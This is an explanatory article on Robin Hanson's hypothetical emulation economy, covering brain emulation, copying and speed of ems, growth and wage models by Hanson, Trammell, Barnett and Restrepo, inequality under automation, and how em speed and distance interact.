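# Emulation economies and the idea of endless competition after AI

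## What an emulation economy is

An emulation economy is a hypothetical future economy in which software copies of human brains do most of the work. The idea comes mainly from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) is the fullest account of it. In this scenario, someone scans a human brain, builds a computer model that behaves as the person would, and runs as many copies as there are jobs that pay for the hardware. Wages fall close to the cost of running a copy. Total output doubles every few weeks, and ordinary humans, who can no longer earn a living by working, live on whatever they own. Some writers now apply much of this picture to AI systems that are not copies of human brains.

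### A brain as software

An *emulation*, or "em" for short ("upload" in older texts), is software that copies the signal processing of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan that making one would take three technologies. One is a scan detailed enough to record every brain cell's location, type and connections. The first scans would probably destroy the brain. Another is a set of models that show, for each type of cell, what signals it sends in response to those it receives. The last is a computer big and cheap enough to run all those models together. If the models were filled in with the scan data and connected to eyes, ears and hands (virtual ones would do for office work), the emulation should talk, learn and work like the original person.

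Hanson usually compares emulating a brain to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can study the old program and write a new one that does the same things, or write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the old machine but not the program. In this comparison, brain cells are the old machine and the mind is the program, so people could in principle make a working mind without understanding how minds work.

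Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the standard technical reference on the subject, rests on the same hypothesis. The roadmap also distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

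The technology is a long way off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method has recorded every signal from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. No one knows which biological details a faithful copy must include. Hanson guesses that all three technologies will arrive within roughly a century.

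Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, largely avoided the question of whether an em would feel anything. He argued that a good enough model must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. This is probably enough for the economics, since an employer pays for what a worker does, but it is obviously not enough to judge whether such a world would be good.

Hanson also assumes that ems arrive while brains are still poorly understood, so people can copy an em, erase it, speed it up or slow it down, and make a few small tweaks, but cannot redesign it. The workers therefore remain recognizably human, with human habits of friendship, status-seeking and fatigue. This allows Hanson to apply ordinary social science to them.

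### Copying, speed and saving

Most of the scenario follows from three things that an owner of the right hardware can do with an em but not with a person.

Loading an em's current state into blank hardware creates a second mind with the same memories and habits, and the two drift apart as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or schooling, so a firm can train a single worker for years and then run a million copies, each with the full training. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that such a population could grow as fast as factories could make computers, provided somebody would pay for them. All the copies descended from one original human form a *clan*, and Hanson imagines each big clan having a single name, like "John", that everyone knows.

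A *spur* is a copy made for a short task and then ended, or retired to a slower and cheaper speed, when the task is done. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Andy Fitch recalls the book's example of a plumber who makes a hundred spurs in the morning and sends them out on the day's jobs. The one that had the most useful day carries on as the plumber, and most of the rest retire. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an em economy, often on tasks of about an hour, and estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. However, most of what a spur learns on the job is lost.

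Speed comes from the brain's structure. A brain works in parallel, with billions of cells active at once, so a model of it spread over more processors runs faster. Hanson estimates that the cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, over a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of an em's thinking therefore costs about the same at any speed within that range. *Subjective time* is time as the mind itself experiences it, and it runs ahead of the calendar when the mind runs faster than a human brain. A *kilo-em* runs at 1,000 times human speed. It lives through 1,000 days, about two years and nine months, between one midnight and the next. (The magazine review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, in Reason, puts this at more than three years, which is a little generous.)

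An em's state is data, so it can be saved. Hanson calculates that ems could afford to store a full copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. If an em's hardware burns down, its latest backup can be started somewhere else. A trained worker can be kept in storage until there is demand for the trade. But stored copies also make theft frightening, because a thief with just one could run millions of copies of it as slaves. Hanson has worried about this since the first essay.

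None of the three depends on the software having started as a brain. An *AI worker* is a copyable AI system that does a job a person could do and is not modelled on any one brain. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes companies staffed entirely by AI workers and expressly sets emulations aside. The advantages it lists include copying, merging and "distilling", which means training one model to imitate another. Ems as Hanson conceives them can do neither of the last two. Arguments that need only copying, speed and saving should therefore carry over mostly intact from ems to AI workers, but those that rely on human psychology need separate support, and readers can easily lose track of which kind they are reading.

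### From an essay to a book

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of minds in machines from the scientist J. D. Bernal in 1929 through the novels of Arthur C. Clarke and others. The first careful technical study was a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle, who thought a complete map of the connections in a human brain was "only a few decades away". Sandberg and Bostrom credit Hanson's 1994 essay as the first look at the economics.

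That essay, written for the magazine *Extropy*, began from Hanson's hunch that uploads would come before AI designed from scratch. After nine years of AI research, he thought that designing intelligence was extremely hard, perhaps harder than copying it. If so, computers as powerful as a brain would exist well before anyone could program them to think. The essay already describes most of the later picture, in which copying sets off a population explosion, wages fall, selection favours people who are willing to live on little, and total wealth still rises. Hanson also calculated that an upload running about 260 times faster than a human could have a body 7 millimetres tall, which would draw 16 watts and glow in the air like Tinkerbell.

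The growth side got a formal treatment in 2001, in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The model covers any machine that can take over a human job, whether upload or AI, and it starts from a textbook production equation:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. As long as only humans can supply labour, the steady growth rate of output is

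g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h that of the human population, and c the rate at which computer prices fall. Once machines can supply labour too, the formula becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson used values meant to be conservative: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β, 0.02 for γ, annual growth of 1% in technology and 1.5% in population, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. The first formula gives output growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles output every 16 years. The second gives 45%, which doubles it every 18 months.

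The factor of ten has two sources. Labour's weight of 0.25 used to multiply population growth of 1.5% a year and now multiplies the 35% annual fall in computer prices, which makes the top of the fraction about five times larger. The bottom of the fraction roughly halves, because investors can now buy labour as they buy machines, so growth leads to more growth. If customers insist on humans for certain services, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time rises from 18 months to 27. The result depends more heavily on computer prices continuing to fall. If they halved only every four years, the second formula would give growth of about 25% a year, or a doubling in a little under three years, which is still far faster than anything on record for the world economy.

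The paper leaves out wear and tear and assumes that factories can build any amount of capital instantly, so it is more useful for predicting the direction of change than its timing. Hanson did mention in passing an earlier projection, based on the long history of economic growth, with a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Hanson attached large uncertainties to that date, and the jump had not happened by the end of 2025.

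*The Age of Em* came fifteen years after the growth model. It describes hundreds of consequences, from the pipes that cool em cities to how much ems swear, while the essay had covered only a handful. It also estimates that the em economy would double in much less than 18 months. Hanson bases this estimate partly on how long factories today would need to produce their own mass in new equipment, and partly on the pattern of past eras, in which farming grew faster than foraging and industry faster than farming. He gets the short length of the em era from the same pattern. Three eras are not many to base a trend on, and these two figures seem the least well supported of the four in the table.

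| | Hanson's baseline | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of total output | a few weeks to a month | about 15 years |
| Typical speed of a working mind | about 1,000 times human | human speed |
| Who earns most of the wages | about 1,000 clans, or fewer | billions of separate people |
| Length of the era | one or two calendar years | over two centuries of industry so far |

The book puts the number of clans at 1,000. Hanson was less precise in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), where he told Paula Klein that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000 times larger in a year and about 17 million times larger in two. This would look like an explosion to the humans outside it, but kilo-ems would live through a thousand years or more of that growth.

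### What kind of claim this is

In the book, Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, applies the standard theory in each field to a world with ems, and combines the results into a single consistent scenario. When one option looks clearly more likely than the others, he chooses it, and when several look about equally likely, he chooses whichever is easiest to analyse. He does not offer the book as a forecast in the usual sense.

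Competition with little regulation is one of these simplifications. In the interview with Fitch, Hanson compared simplifying in this way to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. He also said that the book describes the new era once it has settled down, not the transition to it. In a late chapter, *Variations*, he concedes that most of the book treats the era as if it never changed, although he expects trends within it, such as a slow rise in the share of jobs and capital held by the top clans.

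In a passage of the book that Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, quotes in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the chance of the exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of futures in which his main assumptions hold, and to at least 10% of futures overall. If the book is no help when its assumptions fail, those two numbers, taken at face value, imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. But both are lower bounds, and Hanson gives no test for what counts as useful guidance, so they are better read as a statement of his attitude than as predictions to check later. He told Horgan that any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves a book of its own.

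The assumption about order has since become harder to defend, because AI systems already do paid work and emulation research has got only about as far as the fly. Hanson has not given up the scenario, and presented it again in a 2026 talk for the Foresight Institute, *The Age of EM*. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that AI is unlikely to take every job in one leap, and that the scenario would remain relevant even if ems earned only a tenth of world income when they arrived.

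Reviews of the method have been mixed. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Seth Baum (2017) welcomed the use of social science on a subject that mostly physicists and philosophers had studied, and thought the scenario was a good baseline for others to vary. But Baum also found some of the extrapolation strained. For example, the claim that ems would gather in large cities rests partly on a press article about the size of Amazon's data centres.

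Sandberg's review raises the more general problem that each detail added to a story makes it more vivid, which readers tend to find more believable, but is also one more thing that has to come true. Ten independent details with an 80% chance each have only about an 11% chance of all being right. Professional futurists handle this by writing several scenarios and asking readers to take them as a set, but Hanson wrote only one. He answered the objection by telling Fitch that he almost never combines several details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject most of them and keep the rest of the book. This seems logically right, but it does less to address how four hundred pages of detail about plumbing, law and love affairs can make the scenario more believable to readers.

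Sandberg thinks the economics will probably survive. If money can buy hardware, and hardware with a copied mind on it is a worker, then capital turns almost directly into labour and the economy is likely to grow radically, "regardless of sociological details" and whether the minds are ems or AI. The 2001 model supports this view, since it doesn't depend on what the machines are like as people. Sandberg would like people to test the scenario by looking for the smallest changes in its assumptions that would overturn the result. One of his examples is asking what it would take to make change slow.

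Hanson expects that change will not be slow, or at least that nobody will be able to slow it. He told Horgan that global coordination is very hard, so "competition will long continue", and those who will not adapt to it must decline. Other writers on the long-run future worry about nearly the opposite, which they call *lock-in*, a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. It is not obvious that both can be right about the same world, because if rivals keep copying themselves, competing and replacing one another, nobody may be able to fix the future's course.

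## Why pay would fall toward the cost of running a worker

Hanson expects ems to work most of the time, because their pay will barely cover what they cost to run. Economists call this a *subsistence wage*. It covers food and shelter for a farmer, or hardware, energy and upkeep for an em or an AI worker. The case for expecting such low pay rests on two claims. The first is that when anyone can copy a worker, pay cannot stay far above the cost of one more copy. The second is that this cost will be tiny compared with what people earn today. Economists who have since modelled AI workers mostly accept some version of the first claim, but they disagree about the second, and about what would happen to human wages and incomes.

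### The contract lawyer

Hanson first made the argument in the 1994 essay, using the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer and is approached by somebody offering to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would have to start from scratch. The example at first assumes that she doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. That depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any savings it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

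The copy may not need savings. If lawyers earn far more than the minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware, and the copy can repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lawyer's own feelings also matter, since she may like the copy's company but dislike competing with it for work. Together, these factors determine the lowest expected income at which she will agree to another copy.

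Suppose lawyers earn 100 a year, and one lawyer is willing to be copied as long as the pay is at least 20. Her copies share her values, so they agree to be copied too. Each new lawyer lowers pay a little, because clients have only so much legal work that is worth paying for at a given price. The copying continues until lawyers earn 20. If a second lawyer would accept 15, that lawyer continues to be copied after the first lawyer's copying stops, and pay falls to 15. By then many of the original lawyers have lost their work, even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large share of the profession consists of copies of one person.

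The wage would still fall if most ems found the idea repellent, as long as a few did not. Hanson explains in a footnote that "a few" means enough that they cannot effectively conspire to keep their wages high. The willing ems do not need to know the trade in advance. If a trade pays more than an em's minimum, even after the cost of learning it, and somebody will lend the money, copies will train for it. Hanson expected this to take time, because people learn most jobs by watching co-workers. The first ems would also lack good bodies, so janitors would be safe for longer than programmers.

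Copying might stop because capable ems refuse to make copies that would have to live on the going wage, which Hanson calls a values limit. Otherwise, copying continues and the wage falls until it reaches a subsistence limit, where a worker with any less to live on would produce too little to pay for even that smaller amount.

Hanson concedes that if values stayed as they are now, they would keep pay from falling to subsistence, because few people who would make productive ems would work for that little. But the ems who accept the lowest pay would be copied more and soon make up most of the workers in a trade. Lenders would seek out such people because they are the most likely to repay. He doesn't conclude that ems would become as poor as possible, because an em that copied itself just for pleasure would waste money on copies that couldn't cover their own costs. Its descendants would become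 less common relative to those of an em that copied itself only when it was profitable.

This argument seems right that pay would fall, but how far depends on how much people who are very good at a job differ in their willingness to live on little. If none of the best surgeons would accept less than five times their running cost, surgeons would earn about that much until someone willing to accept less learned surgery. This limit mostly doesn't apply to AI workers, since their developers can decide how many copies to make without asking them.

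A cartel could also keep pay up, but Hanson assumes there isn't one. In a passage from his book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, he assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they "have not organized to avoid competing with each other". Copies of the same person should find organizing easy. In 1994 Hanson thought that some families of copies would control the price by deciding centrally how many copies to make. Software companies similarly charge far more than it costs to make another copy, to recover what they spent on development. So the pressure on pay has to come from competition with other clans, the groups of copies made from other people.

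A cartel of many clans would be harder to hold together, because the gain from cheating grows with the gap between pay and cost. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson gave a similar example to James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked his 1994 essay. In the example, hardware for one em costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An em who needs 10,000 workers for a new business would have to pay them $1 million a year. Or he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would presumably not complain. Hanson's example was about the law, but a cartel's members would face the same temptation, and the cartel would have to do its own policing.

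### Rent, training and a rival

Before the book came out, Hanson gave a more exact version of the wage in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* In symbols, the hourly wage for a type of job is

w = r + T / (N · h) + p

where r is the cost of renting and running an em's hardware for an hour, T is the cost of training one em for the job, N is the number of copies of the trained em, h is the number of hours each copy works, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

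Training would add almost nothing to the wage if many copies shared its cost. Suppose the hourly rent, r, is 1 and training costs as much as 20,000 hours of rent. If a single copy works for 20,000 hours, about ten years full-time, training adds 20,000 / 20,000 = 1.00 to the cost of each hour and doubles the wage. If 10,000 copies each work that long, it adds only 0.0001. Workers today earn more in jobs that take years to learn, partly because each of them must be trained, but an em firm would pay for the training only once.

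Rest makes a much bigger difference. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen must pay three hours of rent for every hour of work, while a spur that works for eight hours and then ends pays for only one. This is why Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. Rent here also includes energy and cooling. According to the book's chapter summaries, ems would spend about as much on these as on renting the hardware.

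The last term, p, is there because a clan with no trained rival has no reason to charge only its costs. A rival would have to pay for its own training before it could compete. If both then cut their prices to the cost of hardware, neither would recover what it had spent on training, and a clan that foresaw this would never train. So some margin has to remain. Its size depends on how close the second-best clan is to the best. A clan that gets 30% more done per hour of hardware than its nearest rival can earn up to about 30% more before employers switch.

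This helps explain the book's best-known claim about wages. Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time ems of 1,000 different humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. With that many people, and that many tweaks to try on each, the best worker for most jobs should have a close rival. A factor of four leaves a fair amount of room for training, rest and a moderate lead over the nearest rival, but a job at which one person was unmatched could pay much more.

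Most of today's wage differences would shrink too. Employers now pay more for unusually clever or healthy people because they are scarce, but a firm could copy a brilliant em as many times as an average one. In the Econlib passage, Hanson notes that firms now hire fewer lawyers than they otherwise would because lawyers cost more than janitors. With a smaller pay gap, a similar em firm would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

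An em on a subsistence wage could still eat well and live in a virtual palace, because virtual food and houses cost little compared with running a brain. It couldn't afford much time off, though, since an hour of leisure at full speed costs as much in hardware as an hour of work.

### The 2001 model

The wage formula says what happens at a given price of hardware. Hanson's 2001 growth model also covers what happens as that price falls. It uses the production equation introduced earlier, Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ, but splits labour into two parts:

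L = H + U

H is human labour and U is labour by machines that can stand in for humans. The equation adds them together, so an hour of one is worth as much as an hour of the other. Under competition, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. The marginal product is αY/L for labour and γY/M for ordinary computers.

An investor who buys a computer at price P wants to earn the normal interest rate, I. The computer also loses value at a rate c as newer ones get cheaper, so it has to bring in (I + c) · P a year. Hardware for a machine worker has the same price, so it has to earn the same amount. As long as human workers cost less than that, nobody builds machine workers, so their number, U, is zero. Wages are then αY/H, which rises whenever output (Y) grows faster than the population (H). Hanson thinks this roughly describes the world so far.

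Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until labour and ordinary computers earn equal returns:

αY/L = γY/M = (I + c) · P

The left side is the wage, for both humans and machines. The right side contains the interest rate, which Hanson assumes is constant, and the price of computers with its rate of decline. So if computer prices halve every two years, wages must too. Human population growth and general technology do not appear on the right side.

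By the same condition, the number of workers, L, equals αY divided by the wage, so if output grows at 45% a year and the wage falls at 35%, L must grow at 45 + 35 = 80% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so the number of workers doubles about every ten months. The table shows what Hanson's values imply over ten years of steady growth. In the last column, customers insist on humans for some jobs, so human labour keeps a weight of 0.05 and machines take over the other 0.20.

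| Change over ten years | Only humans can supply labour | Machines can do every job | Humans keep a weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.5 times | 90 times | 22 times |
| Number of machine workers | none | 2,900 times | about 700 times |
| Pay per machine worker | none | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Human wage | 1.3 times | 1/32 | 19 times |

A machine worker whose wage falls to 1/32 of its old level can still afford as much computing as before, because the price of hardware has also fallen to 1/32 of its old level. A human on the same wage can buy much less food than before, and Hanson notes that wages could fall below what humans need to survive.

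If computer prices stopped falling, c would be zero and wages would stop falling too. Growth would be 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3% a year, which happens to be the same as in the economy where only humans work. So in this model, machines that can do every job cause the boom and the collapse in pay only if they keep getting cheaper.

The human-only jobs make an even bigger difference to people. Hanson's example is work where customers value the status of being served by a real person. Human wages in the last column are 0.05 · Y/H, so they rise with output, at about 30% a year, while pay for machine workers keeps halving every two years. But the share of output that goes to human workers has dropped from 25% to 5%. If that drop happened overnight, human wages would fall to a fifth of their old level and take more than five years to recover. The calculation also assumes that no machine can do these jobs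 at any price, and that displaced lawyers and drivers can all move into them.

Hanson's more realistic model ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers, and machines take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. At any moment, the human wage equals the machine wage times the human advantage in the job at the boundary between human and machine work. Wages can rise for a long time as machines make the remaining human jobs more valuable. If the human advantage has a ceiling, wages must eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, but if the advantage keeps growing across the last few jobs, wages could keep rising. Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if the human advantage differed by only a factor of three between those two points, computer prices halved every two years, and output per person grew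 by an average of 22% a year.

### Whether running costs would be low

Hanson treats falling hardware prices as given. Later models ask what would make a worker's running cost high or low in the first place.

Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that basic theory does not settle what full automation would do to wages. In almost every model, it would greatly raise output and greatly lower the share of output that goes to wages. Wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall. If a unit of electricity can do a day's valuable work, its owner can charge a lot for it. Human pay could therefore stay decent even if a robot can do the same work for the price of some electricity, though many people expect otherwise.

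In one of Trammell's examples, investors can turn capital either into equipment or into robots that replace workers perfectly. The wage comes out as

w = (s/R)^s · (1 − s)^(1 − s)

where s measures how much equipment matters for output and R is the number of robots that one unit of capital can make. The number of robots in the economy does not appear. A billion more of them are like a billion more people, and if equipment grows along with them, each worker is as productive as before. An improvement that makes robots and equipment cheaper by the same proportion does not lower wages either. Wages fall only when robots get cheaper relative to equipment, which raises R.

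Hanson's model is close to that case, because computer prices fall while the price of other capital stays constant. But wages fall less in Trammell's version. If s is one third, halving the relative cost of a robot lowers wages by about 21%, compared with 50% in Hanson's model. This is because Hanson holds the interest rate constant, while in Trammell's example cheaper robots raise the return on all capital, so the rent on a robot falls by less than its price.

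A second way to get low wages is to run short of something that nobody can make more of. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, builds the argument on this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett adds land, W, to the usual equation:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

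If land, labour and other capital all doubled, output would double and wages would stay the same. Land cannot double, so as the other two grow, each worker has less land to work with and produces less. The same goes for energy or any other essential input that investment cannot expand. In the past, when wages fell below what people needed to live, the number of workers eventually shrank and wages recovered. With AI workers in the economy, wages can keep falling to the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than a human needs to live.

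The size of this effect depends on which input is scarce. For example, let labour have a weight of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, the wage falls by half, and a doubling of technology would offset the fall. If labour grows a thousandfold while capital such as factories and railways also stays fixed, the wage falls to about a sixteenth. So a temporary shortage of ordinary capital could lower wages far more than a permanent shortage of land, as long as land accounts for a small and constant share of income, as the equation assumes. If computers and farms could not easily be run on less land, landowners would take a growing share and wages would fall faster.

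Barnett expects both kinds of shortage to matter. In the short run, AI workers may multiply much faster than physical infrastructure. The world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take far longer. Faster innovation might offset this for many years. But Barnett argues that innovation cannot continue forever, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy would determine wages.

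Barnett accepts the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where their disadvantage against machines is smallest, but points out that this guarantees only that both sides gain from trade, not that a human earns enough to buy food.

Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument from physical limits seems sound, but it does little to support a forecast for 2045, or even for 2125 unless AI speeds up innovation so much that we reach the limits early. The 20-year forecast depends mostly on how fast AI workers multiply compared with everything else they need. Barnett admits that faster innovation could keep wages up for many years, so the 1 in 3 seems more like a judgment than a result of the equations.

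Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gets a more cheerful result for wages from a rather similar starting point. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that with enough computing power, machines can eventually do every kind of work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, such as producing energy or food, and the economy can't keep growing unless this work grows too or becomes enormously valuable. Machines end up doing at least part of all of it. From then on, output rises in direct proportion to computing power, and a worker competing with machines earns

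wage = (value of a unit of computing power) × (units needed to do the worker's job)

This repeats Hanson's first claim, that pay equals the cost of a machine replacement. It also implies a strange ranking of occupations. If replacing a plumber takes ten times as much computing power as replacing an accountant, the plumber earns ten times as much, whatever either used to earn.

However, the replacement need not be cheap, because computing power has other valuable uses. Restrepo proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages can never fall below their level before AGI. He imagines moving a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce exactly what such a group produced in the old economy. A competitive economy already uses everyone in the way that yields the most output, so the move cannot raise total output. The group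 must therefore already earn at least what it would produce in the zone, which is what it earned before AGI.

The guarantee covers only the total. People who can do an essential task that machines cannot yet do can earn a high premium, but they lose it as soon as the last of their tasks is automated. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by software progress, the premium falls in sudden drops. Restrepo also says that the proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. A real zone would need at least farmland and energy. Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Barnett's model includes a scarce input that Restrepo's main result leaves out. Restrepo adds that even with such inputs, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, which helps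 people who own some land.

Restrepo and Hanson do disagree about whether a machine could ever make up for lacking the human touch. In Hanson's example, human-only jobs let human wages rise with the economy forever. Restrepo also expects people to keep some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but thinks their pay would stay below the cost of automating them, because otherwise somebody would automate them. Restrepo assumes that a machine with enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether a parent would keep a sick child away from a far better doctor because the doctor was a machine. That seems persuasive for medicine, but less so for a customer paying for the status of having a human waiter, since more computing power wouldn't make a machine human.

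### Poor copies and rich owners

Low wages can go together with enormous wealth. In the table column where machines do every job, each worker's pay falls to 1/32 of its earlier level, but there are 2,900 times as many workers, so total wages rise 90-fold, as does output.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that in every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. Once machines can do the same work as people and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than human workers do. Hanson's book seems to contradict this by predicting that the share of income going to wages will rise, but the two differ mostly in what they count as wages. Hanson counts an em as a worker and the payment for its work as a wage, while Restrepo counts a machine's work as computing power and the payment as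 income for the computer's owner. Both predictions are about equally bleak for human workers.

It is also unclear who would count as poor in such a world. Hughes wanted to redistribute income from rich to poor, and Hanson kept asking whom he meant. The ems with the most copies are the poorest as individuals, but they are among the richest when counted by clan, because their clans have the most members. Humans would have far more income per head than ems, but many would be poor relative to what they need to survive, because a human costs much more to keep alive. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", but later called the question of clans "a really serious problem for the future".

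How well humans do depends mainly on what they own. The 2001 model implies that if people as a group kept a fixed share of all capital, their income per head would grow nearly 80-fold in ten years, even as wages collapsed. On Econlib, Caplan described a conversation in which he and Hanson came close to agreeing on this. As Caplan put it, humans would keep consuming far more than they need to survive, while the machines that vastly outnumbered them would earn only subsistence.

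In the 1994 essay, Hanson explained how the gains could reach ordinary people. Ems would borrow to pay for their hardware and spend a large part of their wages repaying the loans, and humans would own shares in the firms that lend. People would have to spread their savings widely before ems arrived, perhaps by trading part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. Hanson worried that many people would not do this and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake.

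The worry seems justified. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes what happens to inequality when machines can replace labour completely. In the past, extra capital has tended to raise wages, because more hammers make each worker more valuable. It has also made each hammer less useful, which limits how fast the owners of capital can get richer than everyone else. Once robots can use the hammers, neither effect holds, and almost all income goes to the owners.

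The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about 0.75. But rich and poor people hold different mixes. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, which contributes little to an automated economy. The Gini coefficient for shares in public companies appears to be well over 0.9. The essay concludes that, without a heavy tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came and who then saved the most, or to their heirs.

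Hanson's claim that an em economy could make almost everyone better off depends on people owning a sort of portfolio that most are far from having. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022 about 42% owned no stock. These figures don't refute Hanson, because he claimed only that this outcome was possible.

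## Fast minds and the two ways of counting time

So far a year has meant a calendar year, which suits a human shareholder. But growth that looks explosive to the shareholder could seem rather slow to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. How much their views differ depends on how fast minds would run and how quickly output could double.

### What speed costs

An em's cost rises in proportion to its speed only while computing makes up most of the bill. Memory costs the same at any speed, because there is still only one brain's contents to store. Hanson used this to estimate how slowly the slowest ems would run, with figures on the brain from the research group AI Impacts. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains the reasoning. In symbols, an em costs this much per calendar year:

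M + C · s

Running an em costs C · s + M, where s is its speed as a multiple of human speed, C is the cost of computing at human speed, and M is the cost of memory. When C · s is much larger than M, halving the speed roughly halves the total cost. At s = M/C, computing and memory cost the same, and halving the speed saves only a quarter. At much lower speeds, slowing down further saves almost nothing.

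The prices of computing and memory have fallen at similar rates, so Hanson used their present ratio as a rough guide to the future one. He estimated that the slowest worthwhile speed is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. An em that had run at the middle speed since the Big Bang would have experienced a little over a year. The book claims that cost is proportional to speed down to a millionth of human speed, which is the cautious end of this range.

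Running an em faster doesn't raise an employer's cost per hour of thinking, but it requires more hardware at once. The extra speed is worth it when someone else is waiting for the work. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run faster than other workers, since a fast manager can coordinate more tasks. A firm could also speed up the ems on whichever part of a project is running late.

Retired ems would instead run slowly to make their savings last. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of an em that would cost $100 a year to run at human speed and has saved only $10. At a thousandth of human speed, it costs 10 cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings covers indefinitely. At that speed, it experiences one week about every 19 calendar years.

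### Shared speeds and long distances

Ems at very different speeds would find it hard to work together. If one runs eight times faster than the other, a ten-minute explanation from the slower one takes 80 minutes of the faster one's time. Hanson therefore expects ems to cluster at a few common speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it. In 1994 he thought the first ems would gain little from running much faster than people, because their co-workers and machines would still work at human pace. As ems became a larger part of the economy, communities that standardised on a faster speed would become more economical.

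The book's typical speed of about 1,000 times human is a compromise. Jobs change as the economy grows, and Hanson expects the jobs of slower ems to change before their careers end. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argues that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy. If the economy doubles in a month, a century-long career requires a speed of about 1,200 times human.

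Distance, however, favours slower ems. Two kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres of each other. A signal travelling at the speed of light makes the round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. For ems running at a million times human speed, the limit is about 15 metres. Hanson expects typical speeds to rise early in the era and then decline as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

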